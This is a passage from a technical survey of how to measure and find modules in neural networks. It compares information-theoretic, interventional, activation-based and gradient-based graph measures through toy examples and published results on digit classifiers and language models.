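Mutual information can detect relationships of any shape, including those that correlation misses. But two units can share information even when neither passes any to the other. At r = 0.5, h1 and h3 have 0.19 bits of mutual information, although no path leads from one to the other.

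A natural fix is to subtract the information that both units also share with the network's input. This leaves the conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing B tells you about C once you know the input. In a standard feedforward network, it is always zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that the network has no randomness of its own, so the input determines every activation and knowing one unit's activation adds nothing about another's. For example, h1 feeds y1 directly, but x1 and x2 already determine y1, so the fix removes the real link between h1 and y1 along with the false link between h1 and h3.

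Recorded activations also don't show which unit drives which. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network in which one neuron inhibits another. The two neurons respond to inputs in opposite ways, which suggests inhibition, but their activations alone cannot show that the first neuron causes the change in the second.

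### Information under intervention

The team's proposal was to overwrite a unit's activation and watch what changes. The procedure first runs the network normally over the training data and records how often unit B takes each value. It then runs the data again, but replaces B's activation with a value drawn from those frequencies without regard to the current input. This breaks the link between B and the input, so B's value is news to the units that receive it. The proposed measure is

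$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c\mid do(B=b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(B=b))}{P(c)},$$

where do(B = b) means that the researcher sets B to b.

The formula removes the false link in the four-unit network. Overwriting h1 has no effect on h3, so the measure between them is zero however strongly the inputs correlate. It is also zero between h1 and h2, because neither feeds the other. The measure therefore cannot group units in the same layer by comparing them directly, and its graph has to include units from different layers.

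For h1 and y1, the measure gives 0.5 bits when the inputs are independent. At r = 0.5 it gives 0.71 bits, although h1 affects y1 exactly as before. The score rises because of the P(c) in the denominator. If P(c) is the distribution of y1 in the normal run, as the formula suggests, it changes with the correlation between the inputs. Using the distribution of y1 during the interventions instead gives 0.5 bits at every r. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes an earlier measure of causal information flow, published by Ay and Polani in 2008, that has this kind of denominator.

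With that correction, each edge from an input to a hidden unit carries 1 bit and each edge from a hidden unit to an output carries 0.5. Replacing the weights in the eight-node ring with these values gives the input grouping a Q of 0.33 and the output grouping a Q of 0.17, whatever the correlation between the inputs. The two groupings no longer tie, as they did in the weight graph, because each hidden unit fully copies its input but only partly determines its output. Unit h5 would also drop out of the graph, because drawing from its recorded values always gives zero.

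The team had no proof that the formula was right and had tried it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. They were least sure about which values to set B to, and how often. They also did not know how to apply the measure when two candidate modules each span several layers and send information to each other.

The formula still had to be turned into a modularity score. The team suggested computing the information exchanged across every possible split of the network into two parts, then dividing the average by the minimum. They left open how to adjust for very uneven splits, in which the parts exchange little information simply because one is small. The ratio would also have no finite value for a network with two fully separate parts, the clearest case of modularity, because the minimum would be zero. Computing the ratio exactly is impractical, because even 64 units can be split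 in two in about nine billion billion ways. The team hoped to make the calculation practical by sampling splits and using stand-ins that are easier to compute, possibly including the weights.

### What others have built

*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) had already computed a related quantity in trained networks. They replaced a layer's activations with independent random noise, sorted the values into bins and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. They called the result effective information. Because the noise does not come from a dataset, the measure does not depend on how often each input occurs, but it tests combinations of activations that the network may never produce in use.

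They found that, for a single connection in isolation, effective information rises with the weight, peaks and then falls, whereas a weight graph would treat a larger weight as a stronger link. The peak is at a weight of 1 for ReLU units and about 2.72 for sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit's output flattens out near 0 and 1, so at weights above its peak most random values push the receiving unit to its limit, and its output carries little information about its input.

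The calculation took a lot of computation even for tiny networks. Mattsson and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5, kept only five of the ten digits, and used networks with two hidden layers of six units. They still needed ten million noise samples, and warned that wider layers might need many more.

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a graph by using the effective information from one variable to another as the weight of a directed edge. It also adds hyperedges, which join several sources to one target, for effects that the sources have only in combination. For example, suppose an output is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ. If each input is set at random, knowing one input doesn't help predict the output, but knowing both determines it. A graph with only pairwise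 edges would show no connection between the inputs and the output. Yang and colleagues tested the method on small Boolean networks and on a learned model that forecasts air quality, where it mapped influences between monitoring stations rather than hidden units.

Intervening on one unit at a time would understate the importance of redundant units, including the near-copies that dropout produces. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds a network with known modules, including pairs in which either member can do the job alone. Disabling one member has little effect, but disabling both removes the function.

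It is also unclear how to compute Q or n-cut from interventional information. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) points out that information gained by intervening is not symmetric. Changing h1 affects y1, but not the reverse. The standard formulas for Q and n-cut assume undirected edges. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) adds that the 2008 measure need not obey a chain rule, so the information two units send together need not equal what one sends plus what the other adds. Q and n-cut both sum edge weights within and between groups, and with this measure the sums might not correspond to any real amount of information.

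*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) measures modularity without these formulas, in networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. It intervenes on one factor of the data at a time and records how every neuron in a layer changes. The modularity score is high when different interventions produce patterns of change that have low correlation with each other. Computing the score requires a list of factors, and it doesn't assign units to groups. None of these studies partitions a trained network's hidden units by the interventional mutual information between them, so the 2022 proposal remains largely untested as a way to find modules.

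### The case for using activations

Despite the problem with correlated inputs, activations correct several faults of the weight graph. They include the effect of every bias. An activation graph also drops the edges of h3 and h4 when x2 is always zero, and has no link to an output that computes h1 − h2. Correlations also take much less compute than interventions, since one pass over the data is enough for all pairs of units.

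Some evidence suggests that groups of co-active units matter to a network's behaviour. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that masking key groups, typically less than 2% of a model's neurons, can significantly impair its performance. Hod and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for either activation-based or weight-based groups. Activations are most convincing when the question is about a network's behaviour on a particular kind of data and the researcher can measure the network on such data. Even then, a strong edge between two units may reflect a correlation in the world, which the researcher can check only with inputs that lack the correlation. If ducks usually appear under clear skies, for example, the check requires pictures of ducks on an overcast day.

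## Computing a score from gradients

Unlike correlations, partial derivatives don't link two units just because their inputs are correlated. In the four-unit network, changing x1 alone doesn't affect h3, however closely x2 usually follows x1.

However, researchers call several different measures gradient-based, and these can group the same units in opposite ways.

### Sensitivity to inputs and effects on outputs

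Lange and colleagues define input sensitivity by comparing two units' rows in the Jacobian of the hidden activations with respect to the inputs. For each of K examples, they multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products. They then average over the examples and take the absolute value:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_a}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_a}\right|.$$

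The inner sum runs over the input variables, and the derivatives are those at example k. Output sensitivity has the same form, but uses the derivatives of the outputs y_o with respect to the two activations:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|.$$

In the four-unit network, h1 and h2 both have the input row (1, 0), so their input sensitivity is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Their effects on the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their output sensitivity is 0. The values for the other pairs are as follows.

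| Pair of units | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h3, h4 | 1 | 0 |
| h1, h3 | 0 | 1 |
| h2, h4 | 0 | 1 |
| h1, h4 | 0 | 0 |
| h2, h3 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the units by input sensitivity gives {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. All the edge weight lies inside these groups, and half would be expected to by chance, so Q = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Grouping by output sensitivity gives {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}, also with a Q of 0.5. The scores are equal even though no pair of units is grouped together in both cases.

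Unlike the scores from activations, neither score changes if the inputs become correlated, because the derivatives are the same in all four cases, however often each occurs.

The silent unit h5 doesn't respond to small changes in the inputs, so it has no edges under input sensitivity. But raising its activation would raise both outputs, so output sensitivity gives it an edge of weight 1 to each of the other four units. These edges lower the best Q from 0.5 to 0.11. Output sensitivity can therefore count a unit that does nothing on the data, just as the weight graph does.

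### Lipson's case for second derivatives

In *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, the engineer Hod Lipson defines functional modularity as the localisation of function in a system's structure, and argues for a measure based on second derivatives. To test a part, he suggests measuring how much the system's function depends on the part's elements, then checking how much that dependence changes with elements outside the part. The more it changes, the less modular the part is. A car's carburettor, for example, counts as a module because a mechanic can replace it with a newer type without affecting the rest of the engine.

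The first derivative measures how much the function depends on one element. The second derivative measures how much that dependence changes when another element changes. The Hessian is the table of these second derivatives for all pairs of elements. A system is modular in Lipson's sense if we can sort its elements into groups so that the entries are large for pairs in the same group and small for pairs in different groups.

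Wyatt and Lipson (2003), in *Finding Building Blocks through Eigenstructure Adaptation*, give an example with four variables:

$$F = \sin(2x_1x_3) + \sin(3x_2x_4).$$

When all four variables are zero, every first derivative is zero, so the first derivatives can't be used to identify the groups. But the Hessian has an entry of 2 for x1 and x3, 3 for x2 and x4, and 0 for all other pairs. Near this point, whether a small increase in x1 raises or lowers F depends on the sign of x3 but not on x2 or x4. If we use the entries as edge weights, the groups {x1, x3} and {x2, x4} give the highest Q, which is 0.48.

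Wyatt and Lipson wanted to help genetic algorithms, which search for good designs by mutating and recombining candidates, so their function is a design's fitness and their variables are its parameters. Lange and colleagues apply the same idea to a network's loss L and the activations of its hidden units:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|.$$

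To compute it for the four-unit network, we need a loss. Under squared error, with targets t1 and t2,

$$L = (h_1+h_3-t_1)^2 + (h_2+h_4-t_2)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = 2(h_1+h_3-t_1).$$

Raising h1 reduces the loss if h1 and h3 together leave y1 below its target, regardless of h2 and h4. The second derivative of the loss is therefore 2 for the pairs (h1, h3) and (h2, h4), and 0 for every other pair. These values are twice the output sensitivities, and doubling every edge weight doesn't change Q, so the Hessian also gives the groups {h1, h3} and {h2, h4} with a Q of 0.5.

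The agreement depends on the loss. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function and train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct category. If y1 and y2 are the scores for two categories, the probabilities depend only on y1 − y2, which h1 and h3 raise and h2 and h4 lower. In all four cases the outputs are equal, so both probabilities are 0.5. The second derivative of the loss is then 0.25 for two units that feed the same output and −0.25 for two that feed different outputs. After we take absolute values, all six pairs have the same edge weight, so no split has a Q above zero, even though the network and its inputs are the same as before.

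### Gradients during training

The measures so far describe a finished network. Golechha and colleagues also tried a measure based on how the parameters' gradients behave during training, reasoning that weights that update together are likely to belong to the same circuit. They describe the edges as the average cosine similarity of the parameters' gradients. For two units in the same layer, one way to write this is

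$$S^{\text{train}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_i(t)\cdot g_j(t)}{\lVert g_i(t)\rVert\,\lVert g_j(t)\rVert},$$

where T is the number of training steps and g_i(t) lists the gradients of the loss with respect to unit i's incoming weights at step t. Each term is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose we store the four-unit network as a fully connected one, with zeros for the missing weights, and train it on one example at a time under squared error. Then

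$$g_1 = g_3 = 2(y_1-t_1)\,(x_1,x_2), \qquad g_2 = g_4 = 2(y_2-t_2)\,(x_1,x_2).$$

Units h1 and h3 always have a similarity of 1. For h1 and h2, each term is 1 if the errors in y1 and y2 have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. If the signs are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the terms average to zero, and we get the output grouping with a Q of 0.5. But if the two targets are always equal, the errors are equal too, all four units have a similarity of 1, and no split scores above zero.

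The score also depends on which weights we use. If we use the outgoing weights, all four gradients are multiples of the same pair of errors and point the same way on every example, so the measure detects no modules, whatever the targets are.

A researcher who has only the finished network can't compute this score, because it depends on the errors the network made while learning. Continuing the training doesn't fully solve the problem, because gradients of the loss shrink as the errors do. In the equations above, g_1 is zero when y1 equals its target, so its cosine similarity with any other vector is undefined. When y1 is very close to its target, cosine similarity gives the tiny remaining errors as much influence as the large errors made early in training.

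Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the fact that the first derivatives of a loss are zero at a minimum. There the Hessian takes a simple form. For squared error, network outputs f_o and parameters θ_a and θ_b, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial\theta_b} \propto \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_b}.$$

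This is output sensitivity before the absolute value, taken with respect to parameters instead of activations. It can be large even when the gradient of the loss is zero. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so Bushnaq and colleagues define a separate loss that measures how far a changed network's outputs are from the original's. The original network is at a minimum of that loss by construction.

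At a minimum of an ordinary training loss, only the average gradient has to be zero. Individual examples can still have large gradients that cancel out, so comparing units example by example may reveal useful structure even in a fully trained network.

### Derivatives from one layer to the next

Gradients can also link a layer to the one before it. If f_i is a feature in one layer and f'_j is a feature in the next, one way to define the edge between them is

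$$M_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial f'_j}{\partial f_i}\right)^2}.$$

Squaring stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. A feature can be a single unit or a combination of units, such as those Bushnaq and colleagues construct with their interaction basis.

When the features are single units, this graph resembles the weight graph more than a similarity graph, because an edge joins two units when one affects the other. In the four-unit network every connection has a derivative of 1, so the inputs, hidden units and outputs form the same ring as before, and the input and output groupings tie again. When h5 is added, its edges from the inputs vanish because it is inactive, but its two edges to the outputs remain.

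### How gradients can mislead

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change at one point, and that effect can differ elsewhere. In Wyatt and Lipson's function, the Hessian entry for x1 and x3 is 2 when all the variables are zero, but it is zero when x1 and x3 are both about 0.66. The two variables appear only as a product, so a researcher who computed the Hessian only at the second point would miss the link between them. Wyatt and Lipson recomputed the Hessian every 100 generations of their search, around the best solution found so far.

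A score based on small changes can also miss redundancy. Suppose units u and v both output 1, and later layers compute y = min(u + v, 1). Removing either unit leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. At u = v = 1, the first and second derivatives of y are all zero, so a score based on output sensitivity puts no edge between the two units even though they do the same job.

ReLU units cause a related problem. An inactive unit's activation has a derivative of zero with respect to the inputs whether its pre-activation is −0.01 or −1,000, although a tiny change in the inputs might activate it in the first case. An inactive unit in a later layer also hides any influence that earlier units have through it.

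Derivatives that change sign from one example to another can cancel when averaged. For example, two units in a second hidden layer might compute a = |x| and b = x + 3, where x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A network can compute a from two first-layer units, one active for positive x and one for negative x.

| x | Derivative of a | Derivative of b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
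| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products average to zero. Lange and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging, so their formula gives no edge between a and b, although both depend only on x. If we take the absolute value of each product first, the edge has weight 1. This kind of cancellation can't affect input sensitivity in a first hidden layer of ReLU units. A unit's derivatives there are either its incoming weights or zero, so the product for two units has the same value on every example where it isn't zero.

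Taking absolute values before averaging would give edges to unrelated units whose derivatives change sign independently. The products of those derivatives average to roughly zero over many examples, but the absolute values of the products do not. Averaging first finds relationships that keep the same sign, while taking absolute values first also finds ones that reverse, but with more noise.

Positive and negative terms can cancel even within one example. Two units that compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their input sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0 even though both depend on the same two inputs.

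### Grouping by gradients in language models

In a language model, the usual quantity to differentiate is the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They ran it on ten million prompts and gave each neuron the score

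$$a_i = \left|\,h_i\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_i}\right|,$$

where p is the probability of the token the model considers most likely. This estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation were zero. Multiplying by the activation also solves the problem with h5, since a silent neuron scores zero.

Shilov and colleagues listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt. They connected two neurons in a graph if both were listed for the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used a clustering algorithm to split this graph into groups at six levels of fineness, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

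They tested the groups by removing neurons on new prompts. A group passed on a prompt if removing it clearly changed the model's predictions, but keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers did not. A few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts stayed in place. Some group passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, but across twelve or more layers at once on only 3.3%.

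One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the group's effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the original predictions. When the researchers instead kept those six and four of the widely used neurons, and removed all the other neurons in those layers, the divergence was 0.053.

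The six neurons are partly redundant. In another test on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers already removed, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. The search still found the group, so redundancy doesn't always hide units from a gradient as completely as it does in the example with u and v.

Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of scoring the neurons. They used one million prompts to find groups and about 850,000 to test them. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of up to 10,000 groups passed.

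| How they chose the groups | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Groups from the first row, with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Gradients clearly helped, and groups based on activation size alone did no better than shuffled ones. But the tests measure whether neurons affect the model's predictions, which favours a score that measures that effect. The activation score also ranks neurons by how active they are on a prompt, rather than correlating their activations across prompts, so the result is only weak evidence about the correlation graphs that Hod and colleagues used.

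Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used gradients to group tasks. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item in a task came in two versions with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored each neuron by

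$$a_i = \left(h_i^{\text{original}} - h_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i},$$

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original version's answer. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two versions and the difference affects the answer.

They summed each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples and kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive totals. This excludes a neuron that helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the other half, because its scores cancel. Shilov and colleagues avoid this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the score on each prompt.

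Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The same method separated language from reasoning in GPT-2, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 is a much weaker model and did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, so this result makes it less likely that the four groups merely reflect differences in the tasks' vocabulary.

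These results group tasks rather than neurons, and a neuron can appear on the lists of several tasks, so they don't give a partition of the network or a Q score.

Because the score is only a linear estimate of a neuron's effect, Han and colleagues tested it by changing activations directly. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains.

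## Comparing the scores and the groups they find

The table lists Q for the best two-way split of the four-unit network under five ways of building the graph. The weights are the same in every row, and the inputs are independent.

| Edges | Nodes | Q | Hidden units grouped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | All eight | 0.25 | input or output (tie) |
| Squared correlations | All eight | 0.22 | input |
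| Squared correlations | Hidden units only | 0.50 | input |
| Input sensitivity | Hidden units only | 0.50 | input |
| Output sensitivity | Hidden units only | 0.50 | output |

The scores alone could mislead a reader in two ways. The network seems half as modular by its weights as by its correlations in the first and third rows, but only until both graphs have the same nodes. The last two rows have the same score even though their groupings are opposite.

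### Scores without a common scale

The highest possible Q depends on the number of groups. If k groups have equal edge weight and no edges between them, Q is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. Q also depends on how the edges are defined. A weight graph has edges only between adjacent layers, but a correlation graph has an edge between almost every pair of units in a trained layer. Many of these edges are weak, and those between groups lower Q. Squaring the correlations raises Q because it shrinks weak edges proportionally more than strong ones.

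A baseline from untrained networks, like the one Lange and colleagues used, helps with some of this. An untrained network can have a positive Q because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and because a search for the best split usually finds one that scores above zero, even in a random graph. The baseline should come from the same layer as the score it is compared with, since the scores of their untrained five-layer networks varied with depth.

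Subtracting a baseline doesn't give two measures a common unit. Dividing by the spread of the untrained scores doesn't either, because small changes become large numbers when those scores barely vary. It is safer to compare the direction of change, for example by checking whether dropout raises Q above the untrained level under both measures.

### Comparing the groups directly

Partitions are easier to compare than scores because they divide the same units. One standard method is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs. Suppose a layer has N pairs of units, partition A puts N_A of them in the same group, partition B puts N_B in the same group, and N_AB pairs are together in both. Then

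$$\text{ARI} = \frac{N_{AB}-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(N_A+N_B)-E}, \qquad E=\frac{N_A N_B}{N}.$$

E is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance from groups of these sizes. The four-unit network has six pairs. The input grouping and the output grouping each put two pairs together, and they share none, so E = 2/3 and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0-\tfrac{2}{3}}{2-\tfrac{2}{3}} = -0.5.$$

The groups agree less than random ones would. The index is this low partly because the network is tiny. If two measures each split a layer of 64 units into halves that cross in the same way, with 16 units in each combination of halves, the index is about −0.02. So in a layer of realistic size, completely crossed groupings score about the same as unrelated ones.

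Lange and colleagues tried several similarity scores for partitions, found that they gave similar results, and reported one called element similarity. This score is an average over all units. Each unit's value is the number of units that share its group in both partitions, including itself, divided by the size of the larger of its two groups. Identical partitions score 1, but unrelated ones score above 0. Two random splits of 64 units into four groups of 16 average about 0.29, and two random splits into halves average about 0.51. The input and output groupings of the four-unit network score 0.5. Element similarity therefore needs a chance baseline, which the adjusted Rand index already includes.

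Both scores can exaggerate a disagreement when a graph has several equally good partitions. Any two of the three ways to split a ring of six nodes into equal arcs have an adjusted Rand index of −0.11, which suggests that they have nothing in common. The transfer test avoids this problem. If P_A and P_B are the best partitions under measures A and B, and Q_A and Q_B are the Q scores on the two graphs, the transfer score is

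$$T = \frac{Q_A(P_B)+Q_B(P_A)}{2}.$$

For two arc splits of the six-node ring, T is 1/6, equal to the score of each graph's own best partition. For the input and output groupings of the four-unit network, T is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, compared with 0.5 for each measure's own groups. T has no fixed scale, so a value of 0.1 is nearly perfect if the two graphs' own best scores are 0.12, but poor if they are 0.5.

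A weight graph usually covers the whole network, so to compare its groups with those from a similarity graph, a researcher can keep only the units in the layer of interest. This works badly if the groups don't span multiple layers, because a whole layer may then fall into one group, leaving no split to compare. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the Louvain algorithm, a popular way to search for a high Q, returns groups that span too few of a network's layers of weights. In the four-unit network, the weight graph does split the hidden layer, but the tie makes the comparison arbitrary. The adjusted Rand index between its groups and the input grouping is either 1 or −0.5, depending on which solution the software returns.

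In 2018, Watanabe and colleagues combined the two kinds of similarity before searching for groups, by comparing units on their incoming and outgoing weights together. Combining them can erase both sets of groups. In the four-unit network, the input-sensitivity and output-sensitivity graphs each have a Q of 0.5, but adding them together produces a ring of four equal edges. Either grouping then has half of the edge weight inside its groups, exactly as expected by chance, and no partition scores above zero.

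### Four predictions about digit classifiers

Lange and colleagues applied these comparisons to more than 300 fully connected networks trained to recognise MNIST digits. They varied dropout, the L1 penalty and an L2 penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

| Networks | Hidden layers | Dropout rates | L1 strengths | L2 strengths | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 of 64 units | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
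| Wider | 2 of 256 units | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Deeper | 5 of 64 units | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Dropout rates in the basic networks ranged from 5% to 70%. The researchers discarded any network with a test accuracy below 80%, which happened only under extreme settings. They scored each hidden layer with two upstream measures, covariance and input sensitivity, and two downstream measures, output sensitivity and the Hessian of the loss. They used each with and without normalisation, making eight measures in total.

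They wrote down four predictions before running the experiments, and all four turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q | It spreads each function over many units | It raised Q more than either penalty |
| L2 barely affects Q | Rotating a layer's weights leaves the penalty unchanged but would break up the groups | It raised Q |
| L1 raises Q | It removes connections between subnetworks | It had a surprisingly weak effect |
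| The measures broadly agree | They all describe similarity of function | Upstream and downstream measures found different groups |

The argument about L2 leaves out the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately. A rotation that leaves the penalty unchanged would generally change what the network computes, so how functions line up with units may still matter in training under L2. That may be why the prediction failed. Lange and colleagues point out that L1 and L2 left similar proportions of weights close to zero, which could explain why they had similar effects on Q.

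The prediction about L1 partly held in the wider networks, where stronger penalties began to raise Q under the downstream measures. But a penalty only slightly stronger than that stopped the networks from learning well. Dropout still raised Q in the wider networks, though its advantage over the penalties was much smaller. In the deeper networks that advantage grew, at least under the upstream measures.

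Dropout raised scores on the upstream measures most in the early layers and scores on the downstream measures most in the later ones. A researcher who scored only one layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much dropout matters, depending on the measure.

### Why dropout raises the score

Q can rise because a layer divides into more groups or because the contrast between groups becomes sharper. To tell these apart, Lange and colleagues counted groups in a way that gives little weight to tiny ones. If r_g is the share of units in group g, the effective number of groups is

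$$\exp\Big(-\sum_g r_g\ln r_g\Big).$$

Two groups of 32 units count as 2, while a group of 60 and a group of 4 count as about 1.26. Dropout barely changed this number, so the rise in Q came from contrast. Units within each group had become near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can supply similar information to the next layer when dropout switches a unit off.

A simple formula shows how this affects Q. Suppose four units form two pairs, with correlation a within each pair and correlation r between units in different pairs. Then

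$$Q = \frac{a}{a+2r}-\frac{1}{2}.$$

With r fixed at 0.2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.95 raises Q from 0.06 to 0.20. The groups are the same throughout.

Filan and colleagues had already found that dropout makes networks more clusterable by their weights, and Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain this too. Two adjacent layers of two units each can illustrate how. Each unit in the first layer has a weight of 3 to its partner in the second layer and a weight of 1 to the other unit. The lowest two-way n-cut is 0.5. Two of the six ways to arrange two 3s and two 1s have an n-cut this low, so the network would not stand out from its shuffles.

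If we now replace every unit with two copies, the network has sixteen weights, eight 3s and eight 1s, and its best n-cut is still 0.5. Only 18 of the 12,870 possible arrangements of these weights have an n-cut this low. The copied network would therefore look highly clusterable compared with its shuffles, even though it does exactly what the smaller one did once we halve the weights to make up for the doubled inputs.

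This is redundancy rather than division of labour. If we removed the spare units from the four-unit network and let h1 and h3 feed both outputs, the two remaining units would be uncorrelated, so the correlation graph would have no edges and no modules. The original Q of 0.5 came entirely from the spare units. Lange and colleagues accept that the effect of dropout has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. A rise in Q under dropout is therefore poor evidence that a network has divided its task into parts, even when the weight-based and activation-based scores both rise.

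### Upstream and downstream groups

The eight measures form 28 pairs, of which six compare two upstream measures, six compare two downstream measures, and sixteen compare an upstream measure with a downstream one. For each pair, Lange and colleagues computed how similar the groups were, always within the same layer of the same network, so differences in training or architecture can't account for the results.

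Groups usually agreed well within each family but had little in common across families. The transfer test showed the same overall pattern, so it is unlikely that the searches had merely found different good partitions of similar graphs. The split also appeared in the wider and deeper networks. Within a family, normalising the edges had little effect on average, while switching between a covariance-type measure and a sensitivity measure had a moderate effect.

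The untrained networks complicate the picture. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already there before training, so it can't be a sign of learned structure. It may follow largely from the definitions. When the layers above are made of ReLU units, the chain rule gives, away from the points where a ReLU switches on or off,

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}=\sum_{o,p}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial y_o\,\partial y_p}\,\frac{\partial y_p}{\partial h_j}.$$

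The outer factors are the same derivatives that output sensitivity uses. An untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the middle factor is then about 0.09 when o and p are the same output and −0.01 when they differ, so the Hessian is close to a rescaled version of output sensitivity. With only two outputs, these two values are equal in size, which is why the measures disagreed on the four-unit network under cross-entropy.

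Agreement among the upstream measures, by contrast, appeared only with training. It was weak under light regularisation and became very strong as regularisation increased. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image may explain this. Many of them are black in every image, so their weights have no effect on the covariance between two units but count fully towards input sensitivity. In an untrained network these weights are random, which makes the two measures disagree. The training loss does not depend on them, so an L1 or L2 penalty shrinks them towards zero. Under dropout, the measures probably agree because of near-copies instead, since two copies are similar by any upstream measure.

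Training also brought upstream and downstream groups slightly closer together. Strong L1 regularisation produced moderate agreement across the families, but only with the downstream measures that were not normalised. We might expect dropout to increase agreement more, because a useful spare unit has to respond to the same inputs as the original and feed the same units in the next layer, so both families should group the two together. The weak agreement overall suggests that near-copies only partly determine the groups.

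### Groups from weights and from training gradients

Golechha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They clustered the units on both sides of a layer of weights twice, once using the weights themselves and once using the average cosine similarity of the gradients during training. They judged both groupings by C, the share of squared weight that lies inside groups.

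With two groups, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups, and it fell as the number of groups grew. Groups derived from gradients scored somewhat higher than those derived from weights. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the groups are highly enmeshed under either method.

Even the small excess over 0.5 may not mean much, because spectral clustering can produce groups of unequal size. If one group contained 72% of the units in both layers, C would average 0.6 by chance. The published algorithm also runs k-means separately on the two layers and lists no step for matching the groups of one layer to those of the next. If two perfect groups had their labels swapped in one layer, C would be 0 instead of 1. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how modular the network is.

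Because C is a weight-based score, the comparison is only half of a transfer test. It shows how well gradient-derived groups score on the weights, but not how well weight-derived groups score on the gradients. The gradient-derived groups' higher C is still informative, because a weight-based score should have favored the weight-derived groups. Clustering the weights need not find the groups with the highest C, since spectral clustering only approximates a search for a low n-cut and C squares the weights.

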